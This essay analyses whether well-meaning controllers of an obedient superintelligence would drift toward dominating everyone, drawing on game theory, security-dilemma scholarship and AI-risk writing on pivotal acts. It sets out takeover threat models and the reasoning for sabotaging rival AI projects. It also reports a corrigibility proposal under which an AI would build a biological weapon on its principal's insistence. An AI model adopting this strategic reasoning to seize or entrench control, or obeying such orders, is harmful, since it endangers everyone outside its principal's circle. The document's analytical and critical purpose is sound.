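# Would fear of worse actors push well-meaning controllers of a superintelligence toward domination?

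## What is the claim, and how does it differ from saying that power corrupts?

A superintelligence is an AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, a definition close to the one in Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025). No one had built one by late 2026. Much of the writing about superintelligence concerns machines that escape human control and pursue their own goals. A separate problem arises if the machine obeys, because whoever gave it orders would be far stronger than anyone else, and a great deal would depend on their choices.

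The claim is that even well-meaning people who controlled a superintelligence would end up ruling everyone else, because they would fear what a worse person might do with the same power. That fear would push them to disable rival AI projects, watch everyone who might start a new one, and keep control indefinitely. The more familiar worry is that the controllers would be bad people to begin with, or that power would corrupt them. Nobody yet holds such power, so the evidence for the claim is indirect. It comes from game theory, the years when only the United States had nuclear weapons, laboratory experiments, and the conduct of the companies now building AI.

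### The imagined situation

The machine in this scenario is corrigible, which means it carries out the instructions of a particular person or group, called its principal, and lets them correct, redirect or shut it down. Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, explained the idea to the podcast host Rob Wiblin in October 2025 with a counterexample from Disney's *Fantasia*. Mickey Mouse enchants some brooms to fetch water, and they keep fetching it after he orders them to stop, whereas corrigible brooms would obey him.

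The "holder" is the person, group or state that controls the leading superintelligence, and is assumed here to mean well. A "rival" is anyone who has, or might soon get, AI able to challenge the holder. A rival need not be hostile, and a university laboratory with a promising idea could be one without knowing it.

The holder has a decisive advantage, a lead large enough to impose its preferred outcome on everyone else and keep it in place. The phrase is short for "decisive strategic advantage", which the philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized in *Superintelligence* (2014). The lead secures the holder's future only if the holder uses it for that. If the holder does not act, its lead may shrink, so it can still have reason to fear others. The argument depends on this difference between being able to make oneself safe and having done so.

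### Harms's proposal and the people it needs

Harms set out the best-known plan for building a machine of this kind in *0. CAST* (2024), the first post in a long series. CAST stands for "corrigibility as singular target", and Harms proposes making corrigibility the only thing the AI ultimately cares about. Earlier researchers had mostly tried to combine it with some other goal. Harms thinks the combination is fragile because almost any other goal gives the AI a reason to resist correction, which it wouldn't have if corrigibility were its only goal. For example, an AI that wants to make the world good can reason that shutting it down would be bad for the world.

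In *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, Potham and Harms (2025) write that such a system would accept shutdown without resistance or deceit, point out its own possible flaws, and ask for guidance before doing anything irreversible. If told to maximize a company's profits, it would first ask what time period to consider, which methods to use, and how much weight to give to harm to others.

A corrigible AI would not refuse orders on moral grounds, though. In one of the training examples that Potham and Harms append, the principal orders a pamphlet denying the Holocaust and the AI refuses. They mark the refusal as a failure of corrigibility. Harms accepts that a corrigible AI should even build a biological weapon if asked, after checking repeatedly that the principal understands the consequences. So the AI can slow its principal down and inform it, but if the principal persists, the only moral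 restraint left is the principal's own.

Harms thinks corrigible AI is very vulnerable to misuse, and his plan requires a principal with real wisdom, deep benevolence and enough strength of character to stay uncorrupted while holding unlimited power. If no such principal can be found, he calls the strategy doomed and says people should drop it. He would prefer the principal to be a group of perhaps five people whom various governments have chosen for their wisdom, benevolence and stability. The AI would answer to their consensus, so that no single member could redirect it, and existing institutions such as courts would handle disputes among them. He considers the board of a nonprofit with a good record a worse but still plausible choice.

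A reader of the series objected that this might make the whole plan fail. The reader doubted their own ability to name five such people and did not trust the world's governments to find them. Harms replied that he believes small groups of this quality exist. He thought he would have a good chance of finding one if he had a year, money, access and freedom from pressure. He would ask people he already trusted, look for names that came up independently, and favour older people who had lived through intense pressure without being changed by it and who had little to gain. He conceded that he could not do this reliably if the candidates were trying to deceive him, and that he did not expect governments to agree on such a choice.

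The reader's follow-up seems to me the harder part of the exchange to answer, so it deserves stating in full.

People who lack power have a strong incentive to seem benevolent, and nobody can observe in advance how they would use it. Choosing trustworthy humans therefore raises some of the same problems as checking that an AI is trustworthy. Harms had no special method for choosing them. He said that if acceptable principals cannot exist, the only option is to stop research on more capable AI until humanity is in better shape, which he recommends anyway. In *0. CAST* he calls a worldwide halt the most prudent course and offers his plan in case people build such AI regardless. He has since added a warning that his attempt to define corrigibility mathematically "failed catastrophically".

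Potham and Harms also want institutions around the principal: certification, audits, legal liability, and technical limits that block some harmful actions whatever the principal orders. The technical limits fit poorly with an AI whose only goal is deference, but they would matter a good deal here because only they could stop a determined holder.

### The argument, with the corruption taken out

Suppose that the search succeeds. The five people are wise and kind, they stay that way, and the machine does what they ask. Most objections to Harms's plan are now out of the way. The argument from fear starts at this point:

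1. The holder may lose its lead. Someone may catch up, steal the system or find a better method.
2. Some of those who might take the lead are worse than the holder.
3. If one of them won, nobody could undo the result.
4. Disabling rival projects lowers the risk of such a victory. So does surveillance of anyone who might start a project, and so does keeping control instead of handing it on.
5. Each of these measures, considered alone, looks to a well-meaning holder as if it is worth its cost.
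6. Together they give the holder power to interfere in anyone's life at will, and leave nobody able to check it.

The conclusion is that a well-meaning holder is under pressure to dominate people it has no wish to harm.

"Worse" actors include careless rivals as well as cruel ones, because a rival who might build a superintelligence that obeys nobody could be as frightening as a tyrant. The premise also holds with only one bad rival, if the controllers cannot tell which rival it is.

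The argument depends heavily on irreversibility. In ordinary politics, people can survive a bad government and replace it later. A bad actor with a decisive advantage could, by definition, keep its preferred outcome in place. To the holder, controlling too little therefore looks like a much worse mistake than controlling too much. It can tell itself that it will loosen its grip later, but if it controls too little, it may have no chance to correct that.

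An example with invented numbers shows how separate measures can lead to domination. Suppose the holder puts the chance of losing to a worse actor at 10 per cent and counts that outcome as 1,000 units of harm. Disabling rivals cuts the chance to 5 per cent, surveillance then cuts it to 2 per cent, and indefinite control cuts it to 1 per cent. These measures reduce expected harm by 50, 30 and 10 units. If each measure, taken on its own, causes 5 units of harm, each prevents more harm than it causes.

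Suppose there is also a harm of 200 units that appears only when all the measures are in place, because no one outside can then correct the holder's mistakes. A holder that considers only the harm each measure does on its own will miss it. One that looks ahead will stop before taking indefinite control, because that step would prevent 10 units of harm and cause 205.

But the size of the feared loss matters. Someone who thinks a bad victory would last forever might put the loss at 100,000 units instead of 1,000. Indefinite control alone then saves 1,000 units, and even the holder that looks ahead goes through with it. So careful accounting could defeat the version of the argument that relies on drift, but it strengthens the version that relies on enormous stakes. That second version applies only if the holder is fairly confident in very large and very uncertain numbers.

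Plans for good principals already include some of this. Harms expects them to use the machine for a pivotal act, a single large intervention that ends the danger from further AI projects. In one of his sketches, machines monitor computers all over the world. Seth Herd concluded in *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* (2024) that the first groups to control such AI would probably attempt a pivotal act even at some risk. Neither writer assumes that the people in charge must first become wicked.

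### Why this is different from corruption

Lord Acton wrote in 1887 that "power tends to corrupt", which people usually take to mean that holding power changes what a person wants. Rulers come to enjoy deference, stop caring about people they no longer need, and mistake their own interest for the public's. A related explanation is that the people who fight hardest for power may have had bad values from the start. In both cases, the problem is the values of the person who holds power.

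In the argument from fear, the holder's values stay fixed, and it cares about everyone as much at the end as it did at the start. It acts on its beliefs about what other people might build and how they might use it, and on how sure it can be of those beliefs. Replacing the holder with another well-meaning one would change nothing, because the newcomer would face the same rivals, uncertainty and choices.

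The two claims imply different remedies. If power corrupts people, it makes sense to choose better ones, limit their terms and rotate them before that happens. None of this removes a reason to fear outsiders, and rotation may add one, because the wrong person could get in at any handover. Reliable knowledge of what rivals are doing might reduce that fear, as might an arrangement under which a rival's success would not be a catastrophe.

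"Nothing changes" is a little too strong. Two people of equal goodwill can differ in how much they trust strangers and how much risk they will bear. One might also refuse to rule over others because they believe it is wrong whatever it prevents. The argument is that the position creates a pressure that people can resist, but that goodwill alone doesn't remove.

In practice, fear and corruption would be hard to tell apart from outside. A holder that had come to love power would give the same warnings about worse actors, and might believe them, since people are good at finding reasons to keep what they enjoy. The two causes are also hard to separate in historical cases. Many monarchs stood to lose their lives along with their thrones, so a king who crushed a rival family may have been cruel, frightened, or both. The assumption of an incorruptible holder is a way to see how much fear could do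 by itself, not a prediction that such holders will exist.

### Domination without interference

The argument depends on the sense of "dominate" that the philosopher Philip Pettit uses in *Republicanism* (1997), rather than the everyday sense of pushing people around. For Pettit, one party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere, on an arbitrary basis, in choices the other is in a position to make. In his later work, interference is arbitrary when the person affected does not control it. A tax that citizens can contest and repeal interferes with them without dominating them.

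His standard case is the slave with a kindly master. The master never gives a harsh order, and the slave does much as he likes. But the master's power makes the slave unfree even when it goes unused, because the slave can do as he likes only while the master allows it.

A holder with a decisive advantage can interfere with anyone. If no one else can check it, it dominates everyone in this sense from the day it gains the lead, even if it never disables a single project. The measures in the argument therefore lead the holder to use, extend and protect a power it already has. Protecting that power is called entrenchment, which means making one's control hard or impossible for others to end. When people say that fear pushes a holder "toward domination", the claim worth testing is that fear leads it to exercise and entrench a power it might have left idle or given up.

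On Pettit's account, a promise to behave well does not fully solve the problem, because whoever holds the power can withdraw the promise, so everyone else still depends on their goodwill. Similarly, Harms's courts would reduce the domination if they could overrule the five principals and enforce their rulings against a superintelligence, but not if they could act only while the principals chose to obey.

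Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, political philosophers who defend a rival view of freedom, object that unused power reduces people's freedom only to the extent that its use is likely. On their view, an incorruptible holder might take very little freedom from anyone. Pettit answers that a low chance of interference cannot be enough to make someone free, because otherwise a slave could free himself by flattering his master. Even if Carter and Kramer are right, the argument from fear is a reason to think the probability of interference is not low, because it describes how a holder with no bad motives would come to interfere.

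### Preemptive and preventive action

The holder's action against its rivals could be preemptive or preventive. An actor strikes preemptively because it believes an attack is imminent, and preventively to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. Israel's attack on Egyptian airfields in June 1967 is the usual example of preemption, although historians dispute how imminent an Egyptian attack was. Its bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 was preventive, because Iraq had no nuclear weapon and Israel wanted to stop it from building one.

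Many lawyers accept a strike against an attack that is about to happen, but far fewer accept one against a danger that may arise years from now. In 1841 the American Secretary of State Daniel Webster wrote that a state claiming self-defence must show a need that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation".

A holder with a decisive advantage would seldom face an imminent attack from a weaker rival. It mostly fears that the rival will catch up, so most of the measures in the argument are preventive. Preventive measures are harder to limit than preemptive ones, which depend on signs that an attack is coming and end when the signs go away. Prevention depends on what someone might become able to do, and a very large number of people might become able to build dangerous AI.

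A rival's promise never to misuse a superintelligence may not reassure the holder, even if the rival means it, because a rival that had a superintelligence would also have the power, and perhaps a reason, to break the promise. This inability to make a believable promise is called a commitment problem. The holder has the same problem when it tells weaker parties that it will leave them alone.

Rivals can reason preventively too. Hendrycks and colleagues describe a form of deterrence in which states respond to any state's bid for AI dominance with "preventive sabotage". A holder that tries to protect itself may therefore make its rivals less safe and provoke the attacks it fears, a problem known as a security dilemma. The alternative is restraint, or not threatening rivals' survival even when one could. For a holder that accepts the premises above, this means leaving alone some people who may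 later be able to destroy it, on the chance that they will not want to.

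## Why would a holder who is already ahead still be afraid?

Restraint looks less risky when the holder controls a superintelligence and its rivals do not. People usually explain why the holder would still fear them with the security dilemma, an idea from international relations. The security dilemma only partly applies here, and the main reason for the holder to be afraid is the commitment problem.

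### The security dilemma

Herz (1950) gave the idea its name in *Idealist Internationalism and the Security Dilemma*. When groups live side by side with no authority above them, each has to worry that another will attack, dominate or destroy it. Each therefore gathers power "to escape the impact of the power of others", which leads the others to gather more. Herz thought this vicious circle had existed through most of recorded history, and that the atomic standoff of his day was only an extreme case.

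The historian Herbert Butterfield described much the same trap in *History and Human Relations* (1951), with more attention to psychology. A leader who knows he means no harm finds it hard to take his neighbour's fear seriously, even though the neighbour cannot be sure of his intentions. Butterfield thought a great war could start this way between two powers that both badly wanted to avoid one. His account applies especially to a well-meaning holder, because people who are sure of their own goodwill are likely to see hostility when others arm against them.

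Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, asked when the dilemma is severe and when it is mild. A householder who puts bars on the windows doesn't threaten the neighbors. But a British navy large enough to protect Britain's shipping was also large enough to cut off other countries' trade, whatever the British intended. Jervis traced the difference to two variables.

One factor is whether attack has the advantage over defence, meaning that it is easier to destroy the other side's army and take its land than to hold one's own. Jervis suggested measuring this by whether a state has to spend more or less than a dollar to offset each dollar its rival spends on forces that could attack it. If it can spend less, both sides can be safe at once, and an arms race between them tends to settle down. He also asked whether, with the forces each side already has, it is better to strike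 first or wait to be attacked.

The other variable is whether states can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. A state cannot invade a neighbour with forts, so building them protects it without threatening anyone and gives others some evidence of its intentions. Heavy mobile guns are more worrying because an attacker needs them to break through fortifications. Many weapons are hard to classify, though, because the same weapon can look defensive to the state that holds it and offensive to the state it is aimed at, as a Spanish diplomat of the interwar years observed.

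Advanced AI does badly on this second variable because the same capability can serve defense or attack. For example, a system that finds flaws in software can be used to repair them or to break in. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, add that nobody can count AI capabilities the way spies count planes or missiles, and that existing tests of them are imprecise.

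It is less clear whether AI would favour attack. Some analysts expect that it would, for instance by helping people invent biological weapons. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, two philosophers who modelled whether one superintelligence or several would survive a contest, looked at cyberattacks. If each side has the resources to find only one flaw in the defender's software, the attacker will probably find one that the defender has missed. If both invest heavily, the defender may find and repair nearly all the flaws, which may give it the advantage. A holder could presumably invest heavily, so its own computers might be fairly safe, but that would not protect it against a new disease.

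### Why strength might be enough

The security dilemma applies to parties who can hurt each other. If the holder really has a decisive advantage, its rivals cannot do much to it, so it should be able to relax.

Jervis's own analysis supports this objection. He thought the strongest force behind the security dilemma was the fear of being exploited, meaning the harm a state would suffer if it cooperated and the other side did not. States, unlike people, can usually survive a good deal, and one that can survive being cheated has time to wait and see. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain, an island with stable politics, took a fairly relaxed view of trouble on the Continent. Austria had strong neighbours on all sides and might be in grave danger before an aggressor had shown its intentions. The Austrian minister Metternich therefore claimed a right to supervise the politics of smaller states, and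 the British rejected the doctrine. By this reasoning, the holder should be even more relaxed than Britain was about trouble elsewhere.

But strong states have not always felt safe. Jervis recalls the American argument over whether to rush the development of the hydrogen bomb. Opponents thought the United States had enough of a margin to be safe even if the Soviet Union got ahead in that race. Supporters said that if the Soviets had the bomb first, "catastrophe becomes all but certain". Both camps saw the same American lead but disagreed about how bad it would be to lose it. Jervis also notes that leaders differ in how much they will give up for a little more security, and that those who value it above everything else react to very small threats.

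Power can also give its owner more to worry about. The British statesman Arthur Balfour complained that every few years his generals discovered a new region they had to guard to protect the approaches to India, and that these approaches kept moving further from India. Similarly, a holder that felt responsible for preventing a worse superintelligence anywhere on Earth would have far more to guard than one that wanted only to protect its own computers.

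Still, these cases show that strong parties are sometimes afraid, not that their fear is reasonable. To judge whether it is, one has to consider what happens to the holder's strength over time.

### Fear of a weaker future

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) began by asking why rational states fight at all. War is expensive, so there should nearly always be a deal that both sides would prefer to fighting. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* illustrates this with an imaginary Strongland that has an 80 per cent chance of beating its neighbour Weakville. If they divide what they are quarrelling over roughly 80 to 20, each gets about what it could expect from a war, without the expense.

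One reason such deals fail is the commitment problem. Suppose a strong state expects its rival to overtake it. The rival wants to avoid a war while it is still weak, so it offers generous terms for the future. The strong state knows that no court or police force can enforce those terms later, so it may prefer to fight while it still has the advantage.

Fearon stresses that a declining state may attack even if it doesn't expect to be invaded, because it dislikes the peace it would have to accept later. The distrust in his model comes entirely from the situation, because both sides know each other's motives perfectly, those motives never change, and both would like to avoid the damage war causes.

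This is why the commitment problem fits a well-meaning holder better than the security dilemma does. The holder can know that it is safe today and still fear the terms it will have to live under in ten years. Motives also change. Jervis points out that leaders cannot bind their successors, so a promise from a kindly rival today is little guide to how that rival's later leaders will act.

People often keep bargains because they will need each other again, but that incentive is weak here. Fearon imagines two gunslingers who would each most like to shoot the other in the back, but would rather leave each other alone than face a gunfight. Expecting to live in the same town for a long time doesn't protect them, because a dead man cannot punish his killer. A holder that lost permanently to a rival superintelligence would be equally unable to punish it.

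Better information might not help either. In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) gives the example of British leaders before the Second World War, who were unsure of Hitler's aims for much of the 1930s. As they learned more, they concluded that no concession they were willing to make would satisfy him, which made them more willing to fight. A holder that knew exactly what a rival planned might be reassured, or might find its fears justified.

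Powell also shows that several apparently different causes of war have the same structure. In each, one side's power is about to grow by more than the two sides would save by not fighting. The rising side, which is still weaker, cannot promise enough in advance to make up for this, so the stronger side uses its power before losing it.

### When does striking pay?

A simplified two-period version makes the condition exact. Suppose the holder and one rival both want to control something worth 1 in each period, such as the power to decide how the world uses superintelligence. If they fight now, the holder wins with probability p, and the winner has control in both periods. Fighting reduces the holder's payoff by c.

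If they do not fight, the holder keeps all of the stake for now, because the rival is too weak to demand any of it. By the second period, the holder's chance of winning a fight has changed to q. The two then divide the stake peacefully according to their strength, so the holder gets a share q. Because the holder cares a little less about the future than about the present, it discounts anything it gets in the second period by multiplying it by d, a number below 1.

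- Striking now gives the holder p(1 + d) − c.
- Waiting gives it 1 + dq.

Striking is better when p(1 + d) − c is larger than 1 + dq, which rearranges to:

d(p − q) > (1 − p) + c

The left side is what the holder would lose later because its position had weakened. The right side is what it gives up by fighting now, which is the chance of losing something it already has plus whatever the fight itself uses up or destroys.

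Suppose the holder would win today with probability 0.95, the loss from a conflict is 0.2, and d is 0.9. If the holder expects its chance of winning to fall to 0.5, the left side is 0.405 and the right side is 0.25, so it does better to strike. If it expects its chance to fall only to 0.9, the left side is 0.045 and it does better to wait. If its position will not weaken, the left side is zero and it never does better to strike. So in this model, having a rival gives the holder a reason to strike only if it expects its chance of winning to fall far enough.

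The cost of conflict matters nearly as much. With the other numbers unchanged, the holder will tolerate less and less decline as fighting gets cheaper:

| Cost of conflict (c) | Striking pays if the later chance of winning (q) is below |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.34 |
| 0.2 | 0.67 |
| 0.05 | 0.84 |
| 0 | 0.89 |

A superintelligence might push the holder toward the bottom of this table, because the holder might be able to ruin a rival's project by corrupting its software, with no deaths and perhaps no sign of who did it. Jervis noticed the same temptation in ordinary war. When a successful first strike makes victory quick, bloodless and decisive, the winner gains from going to war.

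Trager (2024) argues in *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* that when attack has a very large advantage, wars are likely but tend to be small and short and do relatively little damage. A moderate advantage is worse, because states pay for large armies to deter each other and the wars that do break out are long and destructive. So the conditions that most tempt the holder to attack might also make its attacks less bloody. The losers could still have no say over anything afterwards, which is the harm at issue here.

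A holder can have reason to strike even if it thinks its lead will probably last. Suppose it sees a 60 per cent chance that its position will stay at 0.95 and a 40 per cent chance that it will fall to 0.1. The average is 0.61, which is low enough to make striking the better option if the conflict cost is 0.2.

The model so far treats whatever the rival controls as worth nothing to the holder. That is a poor description of a well-meaning holder, which cares about how people use the power more than about who has it. Suppose instead that control by the rival is worth w to it, so that w is close to 1 for a rival with good values and negative for a tyrant. Striking then pays if:

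(1 − w) × [d(p − q) − (1 − p)] > c

If control by the rival is worth nothing, the left side after a fall to 0.75 is 0.13, which is less than the cost of 0.2, so the holder waits. If the rival is a tyrant whose control is worth −1, the left side doubles to 0.26 and the holder strikes. A rival with tolerable values has the opposite effect. A holder that valued the rival's control at 0.5 would wait even after a fall to 0.5. Fear of worse actors therefore makes a well-meaning holder act on a decline that it would otherwise accept, as the original argument says.

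But this effect has a limit. After a fall to 0.9, the expression in square brackets is slightly negative, so no rival is bad enough to make striking worthwhile. The fight itself carries a 5 per cent chance of handing everything to the tyrant immediately, and that risk outweighs the small gain from preventing a small decline.

In Fearon's version, which has infinitely many periods, the decline needed to justify an attack shrinks toward zero as states care more about the future. Powell objects that this happens only because war causes a single fixed loss, which is trivial beside an endless stream of benefits. If war instead destroys a fraction s of the benefits in every later period, and states are very patient, attacking is worthwhile for the stronger side only if its chance of winning would otherwise fall by more than s/(1 − s). A war that destroys a fifth of the benefits is worth fighting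 only to prevent a fall of more than 25 percentage points. If it destroys 1 per cent, a fall of just over one point is enough.

Powell describes another reason to strike, which applies even when a state is not in decline. Staying ahead may be expensive, and a state may prefer one dangerous attempt to remove a threat over paying to deter it forever. With the numbers used earlier and an endless future, the attempt is worthwhile if staying ahead would cost more than about 7 per cent of the stake in every period. (The figure is the 5 per cent chance of losing plus the cost of the fight spread over time.) A holder might therefore strike to end a race even if it was sure to keep winning.

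These calculations show when fear is reasonable, but not that it usually leads to war. Fearon's example is 1914, when German leaders worried about the growth of Russian power, and Russia could not convincingly promise restraint in the Balkans once it was stronger. But he doubts that this alone produced the war, because the Germans seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down. He thinks the fear of decline made them more willing to run a serious risk of war, and that other causes also contributed.

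He also mentions, as a possible way out, that a rising state sometimes has a reason to limit its own growth or hand over some sources of its new strength so that nobody attacks it. A rival AI project could in principle accept a cap on its computer chips, but this would reassure the holder only if the rival couldn't find better methods that get the same results from fewer chips.

### How long would an AI lead last?

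How far q would fall below p depends on how quickly others could catch up. Leads in AI have so far been short. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have each had the top-rated model at some point since 2024. In late 2024, Epoch AI, a research institute that measures AI progress, found that the best open models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, had trailed the best closed ones by 5 to 22 months, depending on the test. In October 2025, it used a combined index of many tests and estimated that the best open models trailed the best models overall by about three months on average.

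These figures are weak evidence about how long a lead in superintelligence would last, though a holder would have good reason to expect a decline if that lead were equally short. They cover only released models, so a laboratory could be further ahead in private than outsiders know. Followers also learn by studying what leaders publish, and a holder would probably publish very little. Three months may also matter much more when AI is improving quickly than when it is improving slowly.

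Secrecy also makes it harder for the holder to know how large its lead is, because it may not see the projects that their owners hide. Suppose 20 groups might catch up in secret, each with an independent 2 per cent chance of doing so in a given year. The chance that at least one succeeds that year is about 33 per cent. The holder could therefore be right to worry about the groups together, even if it judged each one harmless on its own.

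A rival might also steal the system instead of developing its own. The trained parameters of an AI model are a file, and a copy works as well as the original for anyone with enough computers to run it. Rendall and colleagues cite analysts who think espionage could make any advantage short-lived. They also raise the possibility of secret cyberattacks, which could leave a state confident in systems that an enemy had already compromised. But a holder could use a superintelligence to guard the file, so theft seems most likely earlier, when the system is worth stealing but can't yet stop thieves.

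Some people expect a lead to grow rather than shrink. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) describes a "dominance doctrine", whose supporters think that AI will eventually do most AI research itself. The best system would then improve faster than weaker ones, so whoever reached this point first could turn even a small lead into one that nobody could close. The paper quotes an Anthropic investor document which predicted that companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch. No company has yet pulled that far ahead. The paper contrasts this view with a "replacement doctrine", whose supporters expect slower progress and ordinary competition.

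If the dominance doctrine is right, q rises over time and the two-period calculation favours waiting. The holder should then be most afraid before crossing the threshold, or while still unsure whether it has, and its fear should fade afterwards.

But rivals can remain dangerous even as the gap grows, because they keep improving too. A group ten years behind the holder and falling further back may still become able to design a disease that kills most people. Whether the holder could stop such an attack depends more on the balance between attack and defence, Jervis's first variable, than on how far ahead it is.

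In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's model, a lead can also create a deadline. They wrote it for AI systems that pursue power for themselves, but the timing works the same way for a holder and a rival. The leader wins if it can prepare an attack in less time than its head start plus the time its rival needs to build a defence. Suppose preparing the attack takes 30 days, the head start is 60 days, and building the defence takes 10. The rival will be protected on day 70, so the leader has to start preparing by day 40 or lose its chance.

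Their results depend heavily on the inputs. When they assume an average head start of 60 units of time, an attack that takes 6 and a defence that takes 3, the leader almost always prevails. With a head start of 15, an attack that takes 30 and a defence that takes 3, the leader prevails about 0.3 per cent of the time. They also expect more AI projects to shorten the leader's head start. A holder with many competitors would therefore have less time to find out whether its rivals were dangerous than a holder with a single competitor far behind it.

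### Could anyone have a decisive advantage at all?

Many specialists doubt that AI could give anyone a decisive advantage over states with nuclear weapons. Patell and Guest (2026) explain in *Demonstrating Restraint* that the holder would have to reduce the harm it could expect from retaliation to a level it was willing to bear, which requires several difficult technical conditions to hold at once. They cite a forthcoming study by Coates, which concludes that even a state with the only powerful AI in the world would be unlikely to meet those conditions.

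An example with invented numbers shows why the standard is so high. Suppose a rival has 300 nuclear warheads and the holder can stop each one, before or after launch, with 99 per cent reliability. If the failures are independent, three warheads will still arrive on average, and the chance that none does is about 5 per cent. At 99.9 per cent reliability, that chance is still only 74 per cent. But the failures might not be independent. If the holder relied on disabling the rival's whole chain of command, for example, it might stop every warhead at once or, if that method failed, stop none.

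People who think an advantage is possible have suggested several ways to get one, such as using a superintelligence to find an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or to build a missile defence that lets nothing through. According to Rendall and colleagues, Fearon argued in a 2025 chapter for the research organization RAND that the other side could defeat such methods with countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. He and other sceptics also point out that a brilliant design still has to go through procurement and production before it has any effect, which would give rivals time to respond.

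Rendall and colleagues do not think anyone can settle in advance whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power. They compare people who speculate about it to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. The comparison is a fair warning against confidence, but it applies as much to predicting a decisive advantage as to denying one. Fearon's objection about production is harder to dismiss, because a superintelligence would still have to get its weapons built.

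If the sceptics are right, the holder has more to fear, since some of its rivals could destroy its cities whatever it did, but it also has less reason to strike them. With the two-period case's numbers, no decline makes striking worthwhile once the loss from conflict exceeds about 0.8. The loss from a nuclear war would be far greater, though a holder that regarded the rival's victory as vastly worse than losing the stake could still persuade itself to start one.

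The holder would then face more pressure to strike some rivals than others. A government with a protected nuclear arsenal could continue its AI project, and the holder would have to bargain with it. A university laboratory, a private company or a small country has no comparable means of retaliating. The holder could disable their projects at little risk, even though some of these groups might be its least dangerous rivals.

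## Would a well-meaning holder disable rival AI projects?

In the two-period calculation, striking is worthwhile only if the holder expects its position to weaken far enough. Alignment researcher Seth Herd gave a reason to expect that in his 2024 post *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* He concluded that the first groups with very capable AI would probably attempt a pivotal act, reversing his original prediction. How he changed his mind affects how far we can rely on that conclusion.

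### Herd's scenario

Herd expects the first powerful AIs to follow instructions, because the people in charge of AI projects like power and prefer their own values to an average of everyone's. Such an AI also looks easier to build than one with good values of its own, and its makers can correct mistakes along the way. Herd thinks that even if this second argument is weak, the people in charge will use it as an excuse to do what they already wanted.

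If nobody intervenes, many groups will then have such AIs. The AIs will soon be capable of recursive self-improvement, or making themselves more intelligent without human help. Herd fears that some owner will order an AI to hide, improve itself and take over. Its abilities and resources would grow exponentially while it hid, so he thinks the first owner to do this would probably win.

Herd compared the situation to a one-round Prisoner's Dilemma with many players. Each player does better by attacking, no matter what the others do, although all would prefer universal peace to universal war. A commenter objected that almost all real conflicts have later rounds. Herd agreed about the past, but thought AI could come frighteningly close to the one-round game, because a leader who struck first could be fairly sure of surviving and prospering.

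The game describes a ruthless player better than a well-meaning one. Someone who wants to rule gains by attacking peaceful neighbours, whereas a well-meaning holder would prefer peace and would attack only for fear of being attacked first. Suppose lasting peace is worth 1 to the holder, attacking first is worth 0.8, and being attacked is worth 0. The holder should then wait as long as the chance of anyone else attacking is below 20 per cent. If each rival has an independent 2 per cent chance of ever attacking, eleven rivals bring the total to 19.9 per cent and the holder waits. A twelfth brings it to 21.5 per cent and the holder attacks, although it has no more reason than before to distrust any one of them. This is why the spread of AI worries Herd so much. He thinks the world could survive a handful of superintelligences under different governments, but not indefinitely.

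In the original post, Herd nevertheless predicted that the first group would probably not attempt a pivotal act. If AI improved fairly slowly, the group's system could do nothing miraculous. It would have to sabotage existing projects and then monitor the world to prevent new ones, and the attempt could fail or escalate to nuclear war. The people in charge might also lack the nerve. Herd thought a government would be more likely than a company to act, but also more likely to set off a nuclear war by doing so. He therefore expected AI to spread until there was a disaster.

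Two days after posting, he began adding edits that reverse this. After discussing it with commenters, he thought the danger of letting AI spread was so obvious that the first groups would probably attempt a pivotal act "even if it's risky". He left the original section in place, so the post contains both predictions.

Herd's reversal rests on a hope rather than on any new fact about AI or strategy. None of the commenters' suggestions for living safely with many superintelligences seemed workable to him, so he fell back on hoping that people would see the danger once they had talked to a superhuman AI. He hopes they will declare a worldwide moratorium, share the benefits of their AI broadly to win over other governments, and enforce the moratorium with "hopefully minimal force". They would then use their AI to design a successor with good values that takes orders from nobody, before a sociopath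 could seize the controls.

It is unclear how much force would count as minimal. In a longer draft in the comments, Herd sketches how things might go well under well-meaning, level-headed leaders. A government calls for a voluntary moratorium and immediately has its AI sabotage projects in other countries. If that isn't enough, Herd allows for covert violence, including assassinations.

### Easy to win, or hard?

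A commenter on Herd's post found a contradiction in it. If the first attack wins, that attack is itself a pivotal act, so a pivotal act must be feasible. If a pivotal act is too hard, the attacker cannot stop other people from building new AI and displacing it, so attacking first does not win.

Herd replied that an act can succeed and still be difficult and bloody. People might put it off until it had become bloodier still, or the worst actor might perform it instead of the best. This answer is consistent, because the chance of winning and the damage from the conflict can both be high. But it changes the decision, because a holder that can stop its rivals still has to decide how many people it will harm in doing so. Herd thinks ethical people would hesitate longer over this than others.

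The commenter's second point still holds after the reply. A strike that destroys today's projects but leaves everyone free to start again only delays them. For a lasting win, the attacker must also be able to stop later projects. Another commenter distinguished controlling the world forever from preventing anyone else from controlling it for the foreseeable future, and thought the latter might be much easier. Even then, the attacker would need to keep the power to stop other people's work for as long as the danger lasted.

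### Tyre's conditions

Herd's conclusion depends on what conflict between advanced AIs would be like. Eli Tyre, another writer on AI risk, examined this more closely in *Unpacking the dynamics of AGI conflict*. He concluded that the world needs a pivotal act if there is at least one way of fighting that meets both of these conditions:

- It favours attack over defence, or it favours the more intelligent side over the better-equipped one.
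- People can develop and use it cheaply or quietly.

Tyre thinks some method will probably favour attack, because an attacker can choose any method, while a defender has to be ready for all of them. If twenty methods each had an independent 10 per cent chance of favouring attack, the chance that at least one did would be 88 per cent. But an advantage in one area may not decide a war. German submarines severely disrupted Allied shipping in the Atlantic during the First World War, but Germany still lost. A reader also pointed out to Tyre that Russia could choose among many ways of attacking Ukraine and still failed to crush it.

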